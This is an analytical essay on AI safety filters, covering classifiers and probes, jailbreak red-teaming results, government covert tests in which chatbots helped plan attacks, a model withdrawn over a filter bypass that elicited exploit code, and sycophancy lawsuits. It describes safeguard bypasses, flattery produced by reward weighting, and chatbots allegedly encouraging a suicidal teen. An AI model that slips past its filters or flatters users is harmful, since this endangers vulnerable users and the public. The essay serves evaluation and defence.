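By May 2025 the filters were in use on a new model, Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic was still paying outsiders to attack them, as it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The attacks showed that the filters were unreliable when the harm was clear only from the request and the answer together, because a separate filter checked each one.

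Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that scores the answer in the context of the request. They also measured how jailbreaks affect the accuracy of a model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. It got 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that had got past the old filters. Jailbreaking therefore often makes a model's answers less accurate, but the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

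The single filter was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap filter in front of it that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the expensive filter. Many false positives from the cheap filter are acceptable because each leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

In the final system, the low-compute filter is a linear probe. As an LLM writes, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get one score. This takes almost no extra computation because the LLM has already produced the numbers. For one medium-sized model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

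The difficulty in training a probe is that each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. Suppose two answers share a harmless first paragraph, and only one goes on to something forbidden. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give each position in the text a weight in training:

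*w*ₜ = exp(*s*ₜ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)),

where *s*ₜ is the probe's raw score at position *t*, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and *n* is the number of positions. With raw scores of −2, −1 and 3, the third position gets about 98% of the weight. A harmless opening then counts for very little. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily, as it should, because one false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

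The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines its score with that of a separate classifier, weighting the two about equally. Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers do. This partly addresses the worry that stacked filters all miss the same things. A probe also has access to the model's own computations, unlike the filters in the theorems about prompts and outputs.

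The table shows the results for each stage of the redesign. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk weaknesses found | Running cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
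| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer filters add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

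The gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few weaknesses. If the final system had been no better than the old one, they would have expected to find 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. By the usual formula for rare independent events, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. If the final system had been no better than the two classifiers in sequence, a result this good would have occurred about half the time.

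Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues found that their own updated version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and compared with that figure, the drop is about a third. A rate of 0.05% still means 50,000 refusals in every 100 million requests.

Testers in the bounty programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They had not found one in the two-classifier version either, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty programme that finds no jailbreak sets a lower limit on the effort needed to find one, but only for the people who took part and the rewards on offer.

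### Ready-made filters against published attacks

Most companies do not train filters as elaborate as Anthropic's, and many use ready-made ones. Researchers who publish jailbreaks have usually tested them on models without filters. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks on models with ready-made filters attached. They paired each of 417 harmful prompts, in ten categories, with a harmless prompt on the same topic, and ran ten published attacks against seven LLMs. An attack counted as a success only if the request got past the input filter, the answer got past the output filter, and the answer was harmful.

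At least one filter detected nearly every kind of attack. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. They are probably right about attacks that anyone can copy from a paper.

But no single filter did well against every attack. In one attack on Meta's Llama 3.1, a filter called GradSafe missed every harmful sample, while another called InjecGuard missed none. In a second attack on the same model, GradSafe missed only 3% and InjecGuard missed 61%. A company that tested its filter on only one of these attacks could conclude that the filter was almost perfect or almost useless, depending on which attack it chose.

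Running every filter at once would close many of these gaps, but it would also combine their false positives. Xin and colleagues say that the filters still need a better balance between catching harm and not blocking innocent users. The attacks were also an easy test for the filters, because most were designed to beat a model's refusal training rather than a filter. Someone who knew which filter a company used could choose the attack it was worst at catching.

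### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 as the first overview of this work, draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But the time they needed to get help with biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the institute's testing, gives the times as about 10 minutes and 7 hours.

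That is the best evidence that safeguards can improve quickly. Anyone curious can spare ten minutes. Seven hours of skilled work will put off most people, although it is still less than a working day for an expert.

The improvement is also uneven. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, but those for other harmful content took only 10 minutes. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, also acknowledged that protection varies from company to company. Davies found that a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and he attributed the gains to engineering effort.

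These times are hard to convert into an estimate of risk. The UK AI Security Institute did not name the two models behind the 40-fold figure, and it says the report is not meant for comparing developers. Its experts also have advantages that criminals lack. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the experts unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without any guardrails and access to its internal monitoring models. An outsider would probably need longer, at least until better tools arrive. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human work are therefore now a less stable measure.

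### Covert tests of four chatbots

Anthropic and the UK institute both tested with the companies' cooperation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested without telling the companies. In spring 2026, its investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to plan terrorist attacks. GAO's report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, was dated 16 October and released on 18 November, according to *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

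GAO chose four AI platforms for their popularity and randomly assigned two to each of two attack scenarios, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). One scenario was a bombing meant to kill many people, and the other was an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Safeguards triggered on all four platforms, but the investigators still got usable information from each one in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO did not disclose the prompts, the methods or which chatbot gave which answers.

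GAO's investigators assembled plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, then checked what they safely could. GAO's Kevin Walsh told Cybernews that a bomb squad commander had confirmed that the explosive devices would detonate (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), however, one proposed date did not match any event at the target, and some answers included inaccurate maps or ignored physical barriers. GAO judged the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

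Walsh also told FedScoop (*Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026) that one company had reviewed more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. By the company's count, a third got harmless answers, a third were refused and another group were redirected towards something safer. The investigators still got what they wanted despite the filter's respectable-looking record.

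Account monitoring did not help in time, as one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it varies its moderation by account type and regards paid US accounts, like those GAO used, as lower risk. This is a sensible way to reduce false positives, but attackers can also buy subscriptions.

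Anthropic made the most substantial criticism, which was that GAO had not measured what a person could find without a chatbot, so its tests could not show how much the chatbots added. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison with a web search would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. It also agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to rank the platforms.

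OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators' own. It also replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses had broken its policies, and said the new model refused the prompts behind them. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. The replay also has the same limitation as Anthropic's 10,000 prepared prompts, because the requests did not change in response to the new model's refusals. The investigators had fitted their requests to the old model's refusals and would have asked something else if those refusals had been different.

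The missing comparison makes it harder to judge danger from the tests, but it matters less for judging the filters. The companies had meant their products to refuse this kind of help, but in all four cases a patient user got it. The result fits GAO's earlier conclusion in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that no current system is immune to misuse.

Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* covered tests from November and December 2025 in which simulated users planned shootings, assassinations and bombings. The chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time, but results varied widely. Perplexity helped every time, while Claude discouraged violence in 76% of cases.

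The failure in the GAO case became public on 18 November 2026. Patch time is hard to calculate because the companies say they had strengthened their products before that date but do not say when. The report made no recommendations. The first official response was a non-binding promise of an early hearing on AI safety in the new Congress, made by Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests.

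### Why the subject matters

The results are more consistent than they first appear, because some subjects are easier to filter than others. Anthropic's filters and the strongest safeguards in the UK tests cover a narrow subject. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, and the vocabulary is specialised, so a classifier can be strict without affecting many users. Planning an attack mostly involves ordinary questions, such as which hotels are busy, where to rent a van and when an event starts. People ask these every day, and a filter that blocked them would ruin the product. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about phishing emails.

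Anthropic's own figures give some support to this explanation. With the list for chemical weapons alone, the improved filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the longer list, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but the second is more than four times the first, as one would expect if a broader prohibition catches more innocent people. The successor covers all four kinds of weapon and refuses only 0.05% of traffic, so better engineering can prevent many of the mistaken refusals that a broader list would otherwise cause.

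A rival explanation is that filters work best where companies have put in the most effort. Companies have worked hardest on biological and chemical weapons because a single failure there could kill so many people, and Davies himself credits engineering effort for the gains. The GAO results fit this explanation in one respect. Bomb-making is about as narrow a subject as poison-making, yet both chatbots in the bombing scenario eventually gave instructions for a bomb. Conventional explosives are not among the four kinds of weapon that Anthropic's published filters target.

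Both explanations are probably true, and they reinforce each other, because a company is more willing to spend money on a filter that will annoy few customers, and a narrow subject makes such a filter possible. The available tests cannot separate the two effects, because nobody has yet put the same effort into filtering a broad subject and measured how long an expert needs to get past the filter. More investment should help with questions about bombs, at least, but it would help much less with questions about vans and hotels.

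## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn over a bypassed safeguard

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch, because researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic trained another filter, the government lifted its order, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The government and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of how dangerous the bypass had been.

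### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and released Fable 5 to the general public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying ability, and only its safeguards prevented anyone with an account from using it.

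When the filters flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the software sent it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on launch day. Users saw a message when this happened, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Both measures were in place before the dispute began.

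Anthropic deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1 and nearly all dangerous ones score above 0.8. If the filter blocks everything above 0.5, a disguise that lowers every score by 0.2 would still leave nearly all dangerous requests blocked. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that it would annoy customers.

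Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days, according to documentation that Anthropic published with the model, cited in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak worked only on some kinds of request.

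Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found their own way round the filters, and the government learned of it. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

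The public learned of the bypass and the order on the same evening, so the legal response time counts as zero days. Italy's data protection authority had taken ten days to respond to the ChatGPT breach. The patch time is 19 days if measured until users received the repaired Fable 5, but the withdrawal had already made the bypass unusable on the first day.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, many weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only abilities within the safety margin, and none of those that made Mythos 5 special.

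Anthropic also argued that no provider can currently resist every jailbreak. It said that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. That is hard to dispute, because by December 2025 the UK institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined. In April 2026, as CNAS notes, the institute needed only six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, which was still on sale in June.

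The claim that the bypass involved only routine defensive work is less well supported. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its filters should stop, which includes developing exploits. Fable 5 was therefore apparently not supposed to write the demonstration, even if other models could have.

Most of the government's side comes from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, whose account appears in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests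 to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic complained on 12 June that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Outsiders have not seen that evaluation, so they cannot judge it. Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House first.

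The two sides were partly assessing different things. Anthropic looked at what the technique had produced, while a security official also has to consider what it might produce against harder targets and in the hands of someone who does not report the result. The easy flaws it had found did not show that it could not find harder ones. Because Fable 5's underlying model was stronger than its competitors, a gap in its filters could also matter more than the same gap in a competitor's.

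But that reasoning would also justify restricting other strong models, and the government reportedly had no plans to do so. The government's earlier dispute with Anthropic makes singling out the company look worse. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The public evidence suggests the bypass was minor, although Anthropic supplied most of it.

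### An export rule applied to a chatbot

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, effective immediately. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It could act so quickly because it does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments before sending one. According to Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

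Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the model's parameters probably receives technology in this sense. A chatbot user receives answers, while the parameters stay on Anthropic's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives several reasons to doubt that this second case is an export. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not the object code that computers run.

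Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train its own, a practice known as distillation that Anthropic itself has often warned about. But engineers can also, with difficulty, work back from object code to source code, and the regulations still exclude object code.

The rule that Commerce cited fitted the order badly. It concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country and identified no such use. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court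 on 23 June.

Even if the order was lawful, nationality was a poor measure of the danger, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have complied by excluding foreigners and left the flaw open to everyone else. The order stopped all misuse only because Anthropic could not do this and withdrew the model for everyone.

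As with Italy's ban on ChatGPT, officials could act quickly because they used an existing law, but their authority to use it this way was open to challenge.

### Another filter as the remedy

Negotiations lasted about two and a half weeks. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes some sense because Anthropic knew who its users were, whereas almost anyone could open an account for Fable 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June in a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

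Anthropic's main repair was to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information but not enough detail to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how often the classifier stops attackers who adapt after each refusal.

The software sends requests blocked by the new classifier to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A user whose request is blocked may therefore get much the same help from the weaker model. The repair prevented little harm if Anthropic was right that the bypass was harmless, but it is more useful if the government was right to worry about what people might later have obtained from Fable 5 with the technique.

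Much of the burden of the new classifier falls on ordinary programmers. Anthropic acknowledged that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Many users had already complained before the suspension that the safeguards were too broad. The fallback reduces the disruption because flagged users still get an answer from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 at launch on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A programmer who pays for the stronger model may still resent getting the weaker one for a debugging task.

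The list that Anthropic published after the return shows why such mistakes are hard to avoid. It divides cybersecurity work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
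| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

A security consultant hired to break into a client's network may send the same request as a criminal. Anthropic accepts that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authority, and a classifier cannot determine either from the text. The boundary between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws is also awkward because it depends on what competing models can do, so a request that belongs in the second row of the table today may belong in the third after a competitor's next release.

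Evidence on how well the repaired model works comes mainly from Anthropic. The company reported on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, had tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with the order, because Kessler named CAISI as the part of the department that assesses such risks. An independent comparison of the two versions, including how many harmless requests each blocks, would be much more informative.

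Anthropic also invited outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme as unusually open. Anyone can take part without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may warn other companies that have the same weakness. But the programme pays nothing and excludes some types of jailbreak, including those for biological or chemical weapons.

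### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the June dispute was about how severe the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic began drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

A jailbreak gets a score on each of four measures. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, and breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which it works. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it. The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for example, no quick repair exists, but cannot lower. If the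 capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 however widely it works.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that leads to the same discovery today rates zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

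This rule makes sense for a single incident, since an attacker gains nothing from a model that offers only what is already freely available. It is less reassuring over time, because the baseline rises as companies release stronger models, and a jailbreak that would have caused alarm one year could count as informational the next. The rule also closely follows Anthropic's defence in June. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, as Anthropic found, that bypass would presumably rate CJS-0.

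Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS proposed a similar one. Like Anthropic's, it considers how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the resulting material is and how many people can obtain the technique. Its fourth measure is depth, which distinguishes a trick that works for one answer from one that still works while a model carries out a long task on its own. Depth seems a useful addition, given how the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 developed.

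The more important difference is that Anthropic plans to grade new findings itself, using its scale to decide how to respond. CNAS would instead have CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and then match the government's response to the result. Under such a process in June, the agencies would have independently tested Anthropic's central claim that other models could do the same.

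### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to begin with a small group of government-approved partners, and calls this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 organisations, a figure from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

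OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes safeguards much like Anthropic's. Classifiers check the answer as the model writes it, and in higher-risk cases the software can pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 processor hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The company argued that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, the White House cleared the model for release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

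The delay was much less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable 5 because nobody lost a product they were already using. It also gave officials time to test the filters before the public could attack them. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and legally it was, so it does not count as a binding act. But the request came less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Kessler linked the two in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

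The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that such steps together amount to a licensing regime. The president's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary early access for the government, had stated explicitly that it did not create mandatory licensing.

### Rule by private letter

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, treat the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as examples of "presidential regulation", a term from Meyer and Sitaraman's law review article *Presidential Regulation* (2025), which predates both cases. Meyer and Sitaraman describe presidents who impose economic rules directly, bypassing Congress and the usual federal agency procedures, while judges defer to them on foreign affairs and national security. They consider the result less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation or ordinary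 administrative law.

The Fable 5 order does not quite fit their definition, because it came from a department acting under a statute, but most of their criticisms still apply. Commerce sent the letter privately, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg published it four days later. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that Commerce did not have to consult them about the letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone.

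Some of the criticism came from people sympathetic to the administration's aims. Dean Ball, who had advised it on AI, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that its readiness to cut off foreign users "arbitrarily and abruptly" undermined its own programme to export American AI. A foreign company that lost Fable 5 overnight has reason to look elsewhere for a supplier, even though the models were later restored. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile.

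The reversal was partly defensible, however. Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, and Commerce undid this one in 18 days. Officials who believed a dangerous ability was loose could hardly have spent months on public consultation. Meyer and Sitaraman themselves list gridlock in Congress among the reasons presidents act alone.

A statute could allow an equally fast emergency order and still require the government to publish its reasons and have the evidence tested within a few weeks. Anthropic had accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asked for a transparent process grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein calls the June letter "standardless", which was probably its most serious defect. A company that finds a bypass in its own model cannot tell from the Fable 5 case whether the government will ignore the bypass, ask for a delay or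 order the product off the market.

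## Chatbots and users in crisis

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it too ready to flatter users and agree with them, a tendency engineers call sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but sycophancy is now central to lawsuits over suicides and delusions. A filter has no reason to block a single agreeable answer, which is usually harmless, but several hundred of them can seriously harm someone who is losing touch with reality.

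Most filters look for individual dangerous passages. Anthropic's first output classifier, for example, stops an answer when its highest score so far passes a threshold. Suppose a filter applied that rule to a whole conversation in which each of 300 replies scored 5%. The highest score would still be 5%, even if the replies had together convinced the user that his family was plotting against him. To catch this, a filter has to assess where the conversation is heading.

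### How the flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, which score the model's answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

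Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. The main signal alone favours the frank answer. If users' ratings count for 40% of the total, the frank answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one gets 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, so training favours flattery even though nobody chose it as a goal.

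The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch because of the users' reactions. The trial therefore had the same weakness as the training, since both relied on whether people liked the answers.

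The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it edited the model's hidden instructions, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Counted from Sunday, the patch time was a few hours for the edit and about two days for the full repair.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged sycophancy, but no pre-launch test enforced that rule. The quick repair also depended on users noticing the problem, and although most people can recognise absurd praise, those who believe it are unlikely to complain.

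### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o two weeks after Adam died, so it cannot have contributed to his death. The company then rolled back to the previous version, which he had probably been using.

*OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, by Thubron, reports that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions, and that OpenAI sold a defective product without warning parents of known dangers. The number in the title of Orlins's advocacy newsletter, *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, comes from the complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT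 mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

If those counts are right, better detection alone would not have been enough, because even a filter with a 90% threshold would have reacted 23 times. What happened after a flag mattered more, and the family alleges that the conversations simply continued.

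OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It argues that Adam misused the product and broke its terms of service, that he had reported suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. It also says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times and that he bypassed its safeguards by disguising the purpose of his questions. The court has sealed the chat logs, so outsiders cannot check either account. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company designed it to work.

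The two sides' claims are partly compatible, because ChatGPT could have recommended a helpline a hundred times and still given dangerous answers in between. The referrals show that one safeguard operated, but not that it protected him.

OpenAI itself has provided the best evidence that such a failure is possible. On the day the Raines sued, it published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which acknowledges that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity. These admissions do not establish what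 happened in Adam's conversations or what caused his death.

OpenAI did not explain why the training degrades. One likely reason is that an LLM bases each answer on the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages in an intimate, agreeable tone, the most natural continuation is another message in the same tone, and refusal training based mostly on short exchanges may be too weak to prevent it.

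Other suits concern what people did after a safeguard had worked. In a complaint reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of her former partner, who was stalking her. OpenAI's software deactivated his account in August 2025, but the next day an employee allegedly decided this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account.

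In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whom Canadian authorities hold responsible for the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege executives overruled company investigators who had recommended alerting the police. OpenAI denies that public relations influenced the decision.

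### Repairs from September 2025 onwards

About a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before they answer. This is similar to the fallback in Claude Fable 5, except that the flagged user gets a more careful model instead of a weaker one. OpenAI's approach still depends on software detecting that a conversation has become sensitive.

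Parental controls followed later in September. They let parents link their account to a teenager's, adjust some settings and receive safety notifications. They are most useful to families who already suspect a problem, because someone has to set them up first.

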